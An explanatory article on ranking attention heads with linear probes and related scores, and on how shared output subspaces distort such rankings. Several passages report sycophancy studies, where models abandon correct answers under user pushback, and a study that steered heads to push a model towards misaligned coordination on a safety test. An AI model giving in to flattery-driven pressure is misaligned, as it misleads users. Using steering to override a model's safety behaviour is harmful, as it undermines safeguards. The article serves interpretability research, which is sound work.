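# Ranking attention heads with linear probes, and how shared output subspaces distort the ranking

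## What does an attention head write, and what does a linear probe read from it?

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so researchers who want to know which ones matter for some behaviour, such as answering truthfully, need a way to narrow them down. A common method is to find a direction that separates the model's internal activations on two sets of prompts, then rank the heads by how well each one matches that direction.

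### The residual stream

At each token position the model maintains one long vector. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token, and every head and MLP then adds a vector of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The stream does no processing itself; it is the channel through which layers affect one another, and what one component adds stays there unless a later one removes it. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, write the update at layer l as

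r_l = r_{l−1} + Σ_h a_{l,h} + m_l

where r_l is the stream after the layer, a_{l,h} the vector from head h and m_l the vector from the MLP. The components combine by plain addition, which is why it makes sense to speak of a single head's contribution at all. Below, a_h(x) stands for the output of head h on prompt x at one chosen token position, usually the last.

Researchers use "write" and "read" as terms for matrix multiplication. A head writes the vector it adds to the residual stream, and a component reads whatever part of the stream its input matrices extract.

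### One head, step by step

Take a head at the last token of a prompt. It first computes attention weights: it compares a query vector, made from the stream at the last token, with a key vector for each token so far, and turns the matches into positive weights A_j that sum to one. Next it multiplies the stream at each position by a matrix W_V to get a short value vector v_j. The weighted average of these value vectors, z_h = Σ_j A_j v_j, is still short. In the last step the head's own slice of the layer's output matrix W_O stretches it to the full width of the stream:

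a_h(x) = W_O^h z_h

The model adds this vector to the residual stream. Induction heads are among the best understood attention heads. When a name appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed the name the first time and writes a vector that makes that token more likely to come next.

Program code usually stacks the short vectors of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, W_O. Elhage and colleagues show that this product equals a sum of separate head outputs, each computed with that head's own block of W_O. A head has to be isolated before the multiplication, because afterward every coordinate of the layer's output mixes contributions from all heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that mistakenly treated slices of the layer's output as individual heads, and measured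 how much this changed the results. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, Huang set each "head" to zero first after the multiplication and then, correctly, before it. The two sets of effects hardly correlated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no member in common.

The last step also limits what a head can write. Suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions and the head's short vector has d_head = 128. The slice W_O^h then has 4,096 rows and 128 columns, and every output is a weighted sum of those columns. The outputs therefore lie in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions, 1/32 of the stream's total, and the head adds nothing along any direction perpendicular to that subspace. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) states the same limit for the product of the output and value matrices, whose rank cannot exceed d_head. The subspace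 is fixed after training, and the output's position within it depends on the prompt. Elhage and colleagues give typical ratios of head size to stream size of about 1/10 to 1/100 and observe that heads could easily write to separate subspaces, though in practice many overlap.

### Linear probes and the difference of means

A linear probe is a direction w together with a threshold. To apply it to an activation, one takes the dot product of the two vectors and checks whether the result lies above the threshold. Finding the direction takes two sets of prompts, positive ones that show the property of interest and negative ones that do not. The simplest choice is the difference-of-means direction:

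d = (mean activation on positive prompts) − (mean activation on negative prompts)

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used d to separate true statements from false ones and called the result a mass-mean probe. A natural threshold is the midpoint between the two class means after projection onto d. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses this threshold for a probe on medical question answering. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, chooses the direction whose predictions best fit the training labels, so its direction depends on how the activations spread within each class, whereas d depends only on the two class means.

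An invented case with two dimensions and four activations makes the difference visible. Each class has one long prompt and one short one.

| Prompt | Activation | Score along (4, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, long | (6, 3) | 24 | 3 |
| Positive, short | (4, 1) | 16 | 3 |
| Negative, long | (2, 3) | 8 | −1 |
| Negative, short | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The positive mean is (5, 2) and the negative mean is (1, 2), so d = (4, 0). The projected means are 20 and 4, the threshold is 12, and the probe classifies all four prompts correctly. Logistic regression without a penalty on its weights tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, here (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from d. Length shifts an activation by (2, 2) in either class, and (1, −1) is perpendicular to that shift, so length does not affect the score. Marks and Tegmark describe this as a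 weakness of logistic regression when the goal is to find the feature's own direction, because interference from another feature tilts the result away from it.

Between the two lies a continuous family. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ d

where Σ_W is the covariance within the classes, I the identity matrix and λ a positive number that sets how far to discount the spread. In the example, λ equal to the average within-class variance (which is 1) gives the direction (2, −1). A very large λ gives back d, and a very small one approaches (1, −1).

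The methods can differ much more on real activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of whole-layer activations, reports an average absolute cosine of 0.069 between the difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions. They are nearly perpendicular, although both separate the classes cleanly. In general, a behaviour has no single probe direction, so a ranking of heads depends on which method the researcher chose.

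Length did not affect d above because the two classes were balanced for length. If both positive prompts had been long, at (6, 3), and both negative prompts short, at (0, 1), the difference of means would have been (6, 2), which is the old (4, 0) plus the length shift (2, 2). A nuisance is a property, such as length here, that differs between the two sets but is not the behaviour under study.

The same subtraction gives the class difference of a single head, Δ_h, which is the mean of a_h(x) over the positive prompts minus its mean over the negative ones. Because the stream is a sum and averaging is linear, d at a given layer and position is the sum of Δ_h over every head up to that layer, plus the corresponding differences for the MLPs and the embedding. Each Δ_h is therefore that head's share of d, and several of the usual head scores measure this share.

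### Why researchers rank heads

One purpose of ranking heads is steering, or pushing a model's activations in some direction while it generates text. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues trained a separate probe on each head of LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 question-answer pairs labelled true or false. Each probe read the head's short vector before W_O. Many heads did no better than chance on held-out pairs; the best reached 83.3 per cent. The researchers then shifted the activations of the top-ranked heads towards the "true" side. On a measure that rewards answers for being both truthful and informative, this raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5 to 42.3 per cent. Shifting every head raised it only to 35.4 per cent, so the ranking was useful at least for choosing where to steer.

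A ranking can also suggest where to attach a probe that monitors the activations for signs of, say, a false answer. The same experiments are encouraging for this use, since a single probe on all the heads together reached 84.4 per cent, barely more than a probe on the best head alone.

In circuit analysis, researchers try to trace which components carry out a computation and how they pass results to one another. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, trace an example in Claude Haiku 3.5, where an earlier head writes features related to Zambia at the position of an unremarkable "a", and a later head attends to that position because of them. They also found that a head earlier work had studied for computing the width of a line of text links the pieces of split words and split year numbers as well, which is a reason for caution about labels. A ranking built on two sets of prompts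 reflects only the part of a head's behaviour that those prompts bring out.

### Readable, written and used

People who say that a head "represents" truthfulness may mean any of three things. The information is *readable* at a head if some probe can separate the classes using the head's activations. The head *writes* it if the head's output moves the residual stream appreciably along the relevant direction. The model *uses* it if later components respond to it, so that the model's answer would change without it.

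Readability is the easiest of these to establish. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a logistic probe on the 4,096-dimensional states of Chameleon-7B told two kinds of task apart with 100 per cent accuracy at each of 32 layers. Uniform accuracy like this can't show where the model computes the distinction. A single head has far fewer dimensions than these whole-layer states, which may be part of why Li and colleagues found that probes on so many heads performed at chance.

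Probe accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of a head's outputs. If all the outputs were a thousand times smaller, a probe with a suitably rescaled threshold would separate them as well as before, but the head's share of d would be close to zero. A head may also respond to a direction without writing it. The equations in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) have separate coefficients for how strongly a concept direction guides the head's attention and how strongly the head writes back along that direction.

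Whether the model uses the information a probe reads is a causal question, so testing it requires an intervention. Ablation replaces a head's output with zero, its average over a dataset, or its output on another prompt, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher saves activations from "The Louvre is in", inserts them one at a time while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the test identifies components that deal with that difference.

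Several recent preprints, most of which examine whole-layer activations, report a large gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with 73.9 per cent accuracy on trials where the model had just given a wrong one. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of component features. They ranked the features by alignment with a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them, and the top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing features that were at the top of both rankings flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, while removing the same number that ranked high only for probe alignment flipped 6 per cent, and removing random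 ones flipped 1 per cent. In three models, Sadeghi and Becker find that the direction that best detects truthfulness or sentiment differs from the one that best changes the model's behaviour, and that steering works better with directions closer to the difference of means.

A head may also have a large effect while writing only weakly along the direction an observer would use to look for it, and there is some evidence of this at the level of individual heads. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how a model assembles a word from several tokens. Patching three heads in one layer closed 39 per cent of the gap the experiment measures, but their outputs had an average cosine of only 0.053 with the direction of the finished word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads.

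Even a head that passes all three tests may not do what its label suggests. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examined heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts that ask for the sum or difference of clock times. Task information was readable from the selected heads, and ablating them damaged the answers. Restoring the leading head's own activation at the prompt positions repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Copying that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control patch that did not change the requested operation raised it by 1.338. The head carried broad context about the prompt that the model needed, but the result does not show that the head is where the model chooses to add.

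## How do probe directions turn head outputs into a ranking?

To rank heads, researchers reduce each head's class difference Δ_h, a vector with as many coordinates as the residual stream, to a single number. They do this in four main ways. In the formulas below, ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v, and d̂ is the direction d rescaled to length one.

| Head score | Formula | Data it needs | What it measures |
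|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Percentage of held-out prompts that a probe on the head's own output classifies correctly | Labelled prompts, some of them held back | Whether the classes are readable from the head |
| Projection, or cosine | Δ_h · d̂, or Δ_h · d̂ / ‖Δ_h‖ | A direction d, and prompts to run | How far the head writes along d, or how much of its class difference lies along d |
| Write norm | ‖Δ_h‖ | Prompts of both classes, but no direction | How much the head's average output changes between the classes |
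| Weight-based score | ‖W_O^h W_V^h d̂‖ | A direction d and the model's weights | How strongly the head passes on d when it reads it |

Projection and the weight-based score compare all heads against the same direction. Probe accuracy uses a separate direction for each head, and the write norm uses no direction.

### Probe accuracy

Ranking heads by probe accuracy goes back to Inference-Time Intervention, the steering experiment on LLaMA-7B described above. Li and colleagues took their labelled answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They joined each question to one of its answers, ran the model on the text, and saved every head's short vector z_h at the last token. For each head they fitted a logistic probe on four fifths of the data:

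p = sigmoid(θ_h · z_h)

Here θ_h is that head's probe direction, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The head's score is the probe's accuracy on the remaining fifth.

A linear probe placed before the output matrix can compute any score that one placed after it can. A probe with direction w on the full-width output computes w · a_h, which equals (W_O^hᵀ w) · z_h, the score from a probe with direction W_O^hᵀ w on the shorter vector z_h. In LLaMA-7B, z_h has 128 coordinates and a_h has 4,096, so working with z_h takes much less computation.

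Li and colleagues give 50 per cent as the level of random guessing, but a probe that always answered "false" would be right about 56 per cent of the time, because TruthfulQA has on average 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones per question. The held-out fifth contains roughly 1,180 question-answer pairs, so an accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, and probably more, since answers to the same question are not independent. If two heads' accuracies differ by one percentage point, their order may well be due to chance.

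Accuracy measures the gap between the classes relative to the spread within them. Suppose a head's values along its probe direction form two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance g apart. A threshold halfway between the means classifies a fraction Φ(g/(2σ)) correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives an accuracy of 69 per cent, and a gap of two gives 84 per cent, close to what the best head in LLaMA-7B reached. A gap of six gives 99.9 per cent, so on an easy task many heads have accuracies close to 100 per cent, and accuracy can hardly rank them.

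For steering, Li and colleagues kept the 48 most accurate heads, just under 5 per cent of the total. While the model generated text, they replaced each selected head's z_h by

z_h + α σ_h θ_h

where σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's activations along the steering direction and α sets the strength. They chose both α and the number of heads by trying out combinations on a tenth of the questions.

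Steering worked best along a different direction from the one used to rank the heads. Shifting the heads along their probe directions, θ_h, raised the truthful-and-informative score from 30.5 to 34.8 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent for random directions. Shifting each head along its difference of means instead raised the score to 42.3 per cent. A probe's accuracy can therefore identify a good head to steer even when the probe's direction is a poor one to steer along.

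Li and colleagues also tried selecting individual coordinates instead of whole heads. They ranked the coordinates by the size of their coefficients in a single probe on all heads, and kept as many as the 48 heads contain. This produced more true answers than selecting whole heads (about 55 against 45 per cent), but fewer of them were informative, and the combined score was lower, at 39.2 per cent. It also worsened the model's ordinary text prediction far more. The benefits of steering whole heads partly carried over to other question sets without further tuning. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and from 89.6 to 91.1 per cent on a trivia set.

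Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, applied the same score to sycophancy. In their experiments, a model is sycophantic if it answers correctly, the user objects ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"), and it switches to a wrong answer. They fitted logistic probes to each head and to the residual stream and MLP output at each layer of Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Gemma, the best residual-stream probe reached 99.6 per cent and the best MLP probe 97.3 per cent. Only a small group of heads, in the middle layers, scored high. The researchers then steered each kind of component along its probe directions, using a grid search to choose the number of heads and the strength, and measured how often the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

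| Steering | Gemma-3-4B, answers flipped (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Heads, probe directions | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Heads, random directions | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLP, probe directions | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Residual stream, probe directions | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, although sycophancy was almost perfectly readable from the residual stream. In Llama, the sycophancy rate fell by 26.7 points, but random directions account for 9 of them. The random control varies the direction rather than the choice of heads, so it can't show that lower-ranked heads would have done worse. The gains on other question sets were uneven. Steering lowered Gemma's rate from 52.0 to 44.4 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but only from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent on the science questions of the ARC benchmark.

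It is less certain what the probes detected. Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 most accurate heads in Gemma with the 32 least accurate. The most accurate heads attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's reply to it, while the least accurate spread their attention more evenly over the dialogue. This suggests that the accurate heads may carry social pressure forward to the second answer. But sycophantic replies in this dataset tend to contain stock phrases such as "You are absolutely right", so a head that carries only the wording of an apology could also score high. When the researchers replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, more heads reached high accuracy, so the ranking separated them less sharply.

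In *Head-Specific Intervention Can Induce Misaligned AI Coordination in Large Language Models*, Darm and Riccardi (2025) compared two ways of choosing heads to steer in Llama 2 7B. One set contained the four heads with the most accurate probes, and the other contained four heads picked by steering every head in turn and observing the effect. The sets had only one head in common. On a multiple-choice safety test, the model gave the target answer 18 per cent of the time without steering, 51 per cent with the first set and 92 per cent with the second. Darm and Riccardi suspect that high probe accuracy reflects superficial differences in late-layer activations. That may be right, but the steering also differed in strength and direction. They steered the first set along the probe weights and the second along a difference of means, which Li and colleagues had already found to be much more effective.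 The 41-point gap is therefore an upper estimate of the effect of head choice.

### Projection onto one direction

Projecting each head's class difference Δ_h onto the probe direction d puts all heads on a common scale. The basic score, Δ_h · d̂, is the distance by which head h moves the positive class away from the negative class along d. Dividing this score by ‖Δ_h‖ gives the cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on the size of the class difference.

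Instead of projecting Δ_h onto d, some researchers project a_h(x) and average over the positive prompts alone. This can change the ranking considerably. A head that writes the same vector on every prompt has a class difference of zero, so it contributes nothing to the distinction, but its average projection on the positive prompts will be large if that vector lies along d.

Scalable Attention Module Discovery, the method that Su and colleagues propose, works with positive prompts only. It has five steps:

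1. Choose a vector v for the concept. It can be a difference of means, or a direction from a sparse autoencoder, which is a separately trained network that breaks activations into many component features. For image classifiers, Su and colleagues use the output weights for a label.
2. Collect prompts that express the concept.
3. Run the model once on each prompt and record every head's output a_h(x) at the chosen token.
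4. Compute the cosine between each output and v, and average it over the prompts.
5. Keep the K heads with the highest averages, which the researchers call the concept's module.

In a formula, the score of head h is

s_h = (1/n) Σ_x cos(a_h(x), v)

where n is the number of prompts. Because the method takes the cosine before averaging, a prompt on which the head writes a tiny vector counts as much as one on which it writes a large one.

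To test control over the language in which a model replies, Su and colleagues took a sparse-autoencoder direction for "French" in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B and roughly 100 prompts that activated it strongly. Five of the model's 208 heads, all in the later layers, differed clearly from the rest in average cosine, so the researchers set K to five. They then multiplied these heads' outputs by −1 while the model answered 3,188 questions written in French. The share of answers in French fell from 85.35 to 1.66 per cent. Steering with the autoencoder direction itself, after an extensive search for the best strength, reduced the share to 3.98 per cent.

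This is good evidence that the five heads can control the language of the answer, but weaker evidence that the model depends on them, because reversing a head's output does more than remove it. Multiplying the output by −1 subtracts 2a_h from the stream, twice as much as setting it to zero would, and so pushes the model away from French. Su and colleagues describe their attribution as not causal and note that a module may contain too many heads or too few.

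A module can also cover more than the concept it is labeled with. When the researchers reversed the "San Francisco" heads and asked for five cities in California, the model listed New York City, London and Chicago. They suggest that the autoencoder direction may have mixed several concepts. Projection can't separate them, because it scores a head for writing along v, whatever v represents.

The risk is greater when no negative prompts exist. For a "reasoning" module, Su and colleagues set v to the average activation on the first 100 test problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, without subtracting anything. This average includes everything the prompts share, such as format and length as well as any reasoning, plus whatever is present in the stream on nearly all text. Amplifying the top five heads raised accuracy on GSM8K from 84.61 to 85.44 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and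 from 54.36 to 56.71 per cent in Gemma-7B, though the Llama gain is small enough to be chance.

### Several directions at once

A concept such as "countries" may not correspond to one direction. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2025) replaces the single vector with a dictionary of many vectors. The dictionary comes from the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token and turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. To rank heads for "countries", the method keeps only the rows for country names.

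The algorithm stacks a head's outputs on many prompts into a table and finds the dictionary row that correlates most strongly with them across all prompts. It adds that row to those already chosen and finds the combination of chosen rows that comes closest to the outputs. It then subtracts this combination from the outputs and uses the remainder to choose the next row, typically for 50 rounds. The head score is the fraction of the variance in the head's outputs that the chosen rows explain. Computing the score requires no negative prompts, and multiplying all of a head's outputs by a constant doesn't change it.

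Basile and colleagues compared this score with a simpler one that averages the raw scores a head's output gives to country tokens. Apart from the model's final normalisation, the simpler score is an ordinary projection, because the average of the dot products with many rows equals one dot product with their average. They then reversed the sign of selected heads among Mistral-7B's 1,024 and had the model answer trivia questions. Reversing eight or more heads chosen by the dictionary method noticeably lowered performance on questions whose answer was a country, and lowered it more gradually on the rest. Reversing the heads chosen by simple projection also lowered performance, but equally for both groups of questions. Reversing random heads from the same layers, drawn ten times, had no significant effect.

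In this test, the single-direction ranking found heads that matter for answering questions in general, while the dictionary method found more specific heads. But the dictionary method also differs in two ways: it uses several directions, and it divides out the size of a head's output. Some heads may have ranked higher in the single-direction ranking only because their outputs are large.

The advantage was less clear for toxic language, where the researchers started from an incomplete list of offensive words. On one of two test sets, reversing eight heads cut toxic replies to 83 per cent of their usual number with the dictionary method and 81 per cent with simple projection. Reversing 32 heads cut them to 49 and 68 per cent, respectively.

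They also ranked heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, on several image-classification tasks. Two sets of digit images shared 13 of their top 16 heads, a Jaccard similarity (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets) of 0.68. Handwritten digits and satellite images shared none of their top heads. Some of the agreement between the digit tasks follows from the method, since both use the same ten class names and so the same dictionary. But reversing the heads chosen on one digit set also cut accuracy on the other to less than half its normal level, so the overlap also shows up in the model's behavior.

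### Write norm

Write norm drops the direction altogether and asks only how far the head's mean output moves between the classes. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, a single-author preprint, computes it as

‖W_O^h (z̄_h⁺ − z̄_h⁻)‖

where z̄_h⁺ and z̄_h⁻ are the head's mean short vectors on positive and negative prompts. Multiplying their difference by W_O^h gives Δ_h, so this is simply ‖Δ_h‖. Pandey uses 200 pairs of prompts per task and reads the activations at the last prompt token. The purpose is to compare the top heads for sycophancy with the top heads for recognising false statements, a comparison to which a later section is devoted.

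The relation to projection is Pythagoras' theorem. If Δ_h⊥ is the part of the class difference perpendicular to d, then

‖Δ_h‖² = (Δ_h · d̂)² + ‖Δ_h⊥‖²

A head's write norm is never smaller than its projection onto d, and the cosine is the projection divided by the write norm. The part of the write perpendicular to d may be irrelevant to the behaviour, or it may be something that a single direction missed. The main advantage of the write norm is that it doesn't require the researcher to have found the right d, but any difference between the two sets of prompts raises the score, whatever its direction.

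Pandey describes the write norm as a form of direct logit attribution, an established measure of how much a component's output raises the model's score for a particular token. But direct logit attribution projects the output onto the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to that token, so a head can have a large write norm and no direct effect on the answer token. Pandey reports that in models of up to 8 billion parameters, patching heads one at a time reproduced the write-norm ranking. In larger models such sweeps took too much compute, and the preprint tests the selected heads mostly as a group.

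Sampling noise always inflates a write norm. Even if a head's true class difference is zero, the two sample means will differ slightly, and a length can't be negative. For independent prompts the expected value is

E‖Δ̂_h‖² = ‖Δ_h‖² + V₊/n₊ + V₋/n₋

where Δ̂_h is the class difference in the sample, V₊ and V₋ are the head's total variances within each class (summed over coordinates), and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of prompts. With 200 prompts in each class and equal variances V, a head with no class difference would have a typical write norm of about 0.1√V. A head whose output varies a great deal for unrelated reasons thus starts with an advantage. Shuffling the class labels and recomputing the score shows how large that advantage is for each head.

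Projection has a similar problem if the researcher estimates d from the same prompts used to score the heads. Any chance fluctuation in a head's output then also enters d, and its product with itself is always positive, which biases the head's score upward. Estimating d on half of the prompts and scoring the heads on the other half removes this bias.

### The weight-based score

The first three scores depend on what a head does on particular prompts. The weight-based score needs no prompts once the researcher has d. It follows from the steps by which a head computes its output. Suppose that the stream at an earlier position j contains the direction d̂ with strength c, on top of everything else. The head's value vector at j then contains c W_V^h d̂, and its output, with A_j as the attention weight on position j, contains

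A_j c W_O^h W_V^h d̂

If the head gave position j its full attention, it would multiply the size of the d̂ component by the length of W_O^h W_V^h d̂. This factor leaves out the normalisation that most models apply to the stream before the head reads it. A researcher can absorb the normalisation's fixed weights into W_V^h, but not its overall scale, which varies from token to token.

A high score means that the head strongly passes on d, but whether this matters also depends on where the head attends and on the direction of its output. A head that never attends to positions where d is present has no d to pass on, however high its score. The matrix product W_O^h W_V^h can also turn d̂ into a completely different direction, in which case the head reads d but does not write along it. Projecting the result onto d̂, which gives d̂ · W_O^h W_V^h d̂, shows whether the head writes along d.

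Heads with large weights score high for almost any direction, so a natural correction is to divide each head's score by its typical gain, the root-mean-square length of the result for a random direction. In a stream of D dimensions, this gain is ‖W_O^h W_V^h‖_F / √D, where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A ratio well above one means that the head passes on d more strongly than it does a typical direction.

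Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same value vectors. Darm and Riccardi note that Llama 3.1 8B and two other models they tested do this. These heads have the same W_V, so their weight-based scores can differ only because of their output matrices. At least one experiment, discussed in a later section, ranked heads by the weight-based score.

### Which scores divide a total

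Because d is the sum of the components' class differences, taking the dot product with d̂ gives

‖d‖ = Σ_h Δ_h · d̂ + (the same for the MLPs and the embedding)

The projections therefore add up exactly to the length of d. Suppose two heads and one MLP together produce d = (4, 3), which has length 5.

| Component | Class difference | Projection onto d | Write norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 0) | 2.4 | 3.00 |
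| Head B | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 2.24 |
| MLP | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Sum | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 6.24 |

Head A accounts for 48 per cent of d, head B for 40 per cent and the MLP for 12 per cent. If one component writes against d, its share is negative and the other shares must add up to more than 100 per cent.

The write norms add up to 6.24, not 5, because the components write partly in different directions, and those parts don't add along d. A sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so dividing a head's write norm by the total of the norms doesn't give its share of anything in the stream. Cosines don't add either, because each has a different divisor.

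Probe accuracies are even less like shares of a total. In LLaMA-7B, a probe on all the heads together was barely more accurate than a probe on the best head. Many heads evidently carry the same information, and each gets full credit for it. Projection would divide that credit according to how much each head writes along the probe direction.

The exact split holds for any fixed direction w, whether it comes from a logistic probe or a sparse autoencoder. The total is then the projection of d onto w instead of the length of d. The split requires the raw stream, before a later component normalises it as input. Gemma models need an extra step because they normalise the attention output before adding it to the stream, as Darm and Riccardi point out. One has to apply the same rescaling to each head's output, prompt by prompt, or the parts won't sum to what the model added.

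A ranking can be wrong even when the split is exact. If d contains a component for prompt length, the scores of heads that write prompt length will include that contribution, and the calculation doesn't separate it from the relevant part. The split also counts only what each head writes directly. If an early head supplies information that a later MLP turns into a large vector along d, the whole vector is credited to the MLP.

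### Choices that change the order

Two researchers who use the same score on the same model can still get different rankings, because they have to settle several details first.

A head's rank depends on where in the text its activations are read. Li and colleagues read them at the end of a finished answer, so their probes measure whether a head distinguishes true from false text that has already been written. Pandey reads them at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Basile and colleagues average over all tokens of a trivia question. A head that is active only at one of these places will rank high in one study and low in another. Pandey warns that tokenizers sometimes merge neighbouring spaces in chat prompts, which can shift the measured position by a token without any error message.

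Su and colleagues usually take the concept vector from the final layer, where every head could have contributed. If d comes from layer 15 of a 32-layer model, a head in layer 20 had no part in producing it. The head's projection onto d is still valid, but it measures whether the head adds to a direction that other components have already written. The weight-based score instead requires d to be in the stream before the head's layer, since the head can't otherwise pass it on.

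The unnormalised projection of a head's output onto a direction d grows with the size of the output, but the cosine similarity between the output and d does not. The projection is better for finding which heads produced d, since a head that writes almost nothing produced almost none of it. The cosine is better for finding heads that specialise in d, but it can rank a head with a negligible output first. Dividing the projection by its spread within the classes gives a third ranking, close to the ranking by probe accuracy if every head had to use d as its probe direction.

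Some heads write against d, so their projections onto it are negative. A ranking by signed projection puts these heads last, while a ranking by absolute value may put them first. Su and colleagues keep the heads with the highest signed cosines, so their modules leave out heads that write against d. Probe accuracy, write norm and the explained variance in *Head Pursuit* don't indicate the sign. The missing sign matters little if each head is then steered along its own direction, but it matters more for ablation. Removing a head that writes along d together with one that writes against it can leave the stream almost unchanged, and both heads will then look unimportant.

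There is no agreed way to set K, the number of top-ranked heads to keep. Su and colleagues look for a gap in the sorted scores and keep between three and ten heads, depending on the concept and the model. Pandey sets K to the square root of the total number of heads, rounded up. Two unrelated rankings would then share about one of their top K heads by chance, which is convenient for comparing tasks. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, this formula gives 15 heads, three times as many as Su and colleagues kept for "French". Basile and colleagues report results for several values of K, so readers can see where an effect begins. Li and colleagues chose 48 because it gave the best balance of results when they steered the model. That choice depends on the steering strength and on how much disruption the researcher will tolerate, so 48 isn't necessarily the number of heads that carry truthfulness.

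## Why do different heads write into the same subspace?

A probe direction picks up the output of every head that writes along it, so a ranking depends on how much the heads' outputs overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable because the residual stream has too few dimensions for every head to have its own subspace.

### Counting dimensions

GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 12 heads per layer, each of which can write into a 64-dimensional subspace. Since 12 × 64 = 768, the subspaces of one layer's heads could fill the stream without overlapping. The same is true of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 heads of 128 dimensions per layer and a stream of 4,096 dimensions.

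Every layer writes into the same residual stream. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 9,216 output dimensions between them, 12 times as many as the stream has, and Llama's 1,024 heads have 32 times as many as its stream has. If the heads of the first layer divided up the whole stream, every head in every later layer would overlap with at least one of them. The MLPs also take up room in the stream.

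This explains why heads must overlap somewhere, but not why particular heads share particular directions, since a model could also spread the overlap thinly over all of them.

### Where a head can write and where it does

The columns of W_O^h determine the subspace a head *can* write into, but its outputs on real text may fill only part of it. Two heads might have 64-dimensional subspaces that share only one direction, so their weights hardly overlap. But if nine tenths of the variation in each head's output lies along that direction, their outputs will mostly overlap. Conversely, two heads with identical subspaces may use different halves of them. Overlap in weights and overlap in outputs therefore need to be measured separately.

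An early sign that heads use their subspaces unevenly came from vision models. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) passed 80,000 images through several vision transformers. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which each head's outputs varied most. The leading direction accounted for about half of a head's variance in early layers and about a tenth in late layers, which is still a lot for one direction among dozens.

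They also matched heads in one model, OpenCLIP, to short text descriptions, once using each head's full output and once using only its leading direction. For some heads the two sets of descriptions were nearly the same, so one direction captured most of what the head did. For others the descriptions differed substantially. Because this analysis treated each head separately, it doesn't show whether two heads share a leading direction.

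### The effective rank of attention outputs

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured the summed output of all the heads in a layer. In their main experiment they collected 10 million output vectors from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and subtracted the mean. They then computed the singular values σ_k, which measure how far the vectors spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank turns these values into a count of dimensions:

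p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

If the outputs spread equally along ten directions and no others, the effective rank is 10. If they spread along only two directions, three times as far along one as the other, the effective rank is about 1.75.

The effective rank of the attention outputs was about 2,500 out of 4,096, or roughly 60 per cent, compared with around 90 per cent for the MLP outputs and the residual stream. Repeating the estimate on fresh samples of 10 million tokens changed it by less than one dimension on average. The attention outputs' effective rank also rises with depth, from 2,351 in layer 7 to 2,654 in layer 23.

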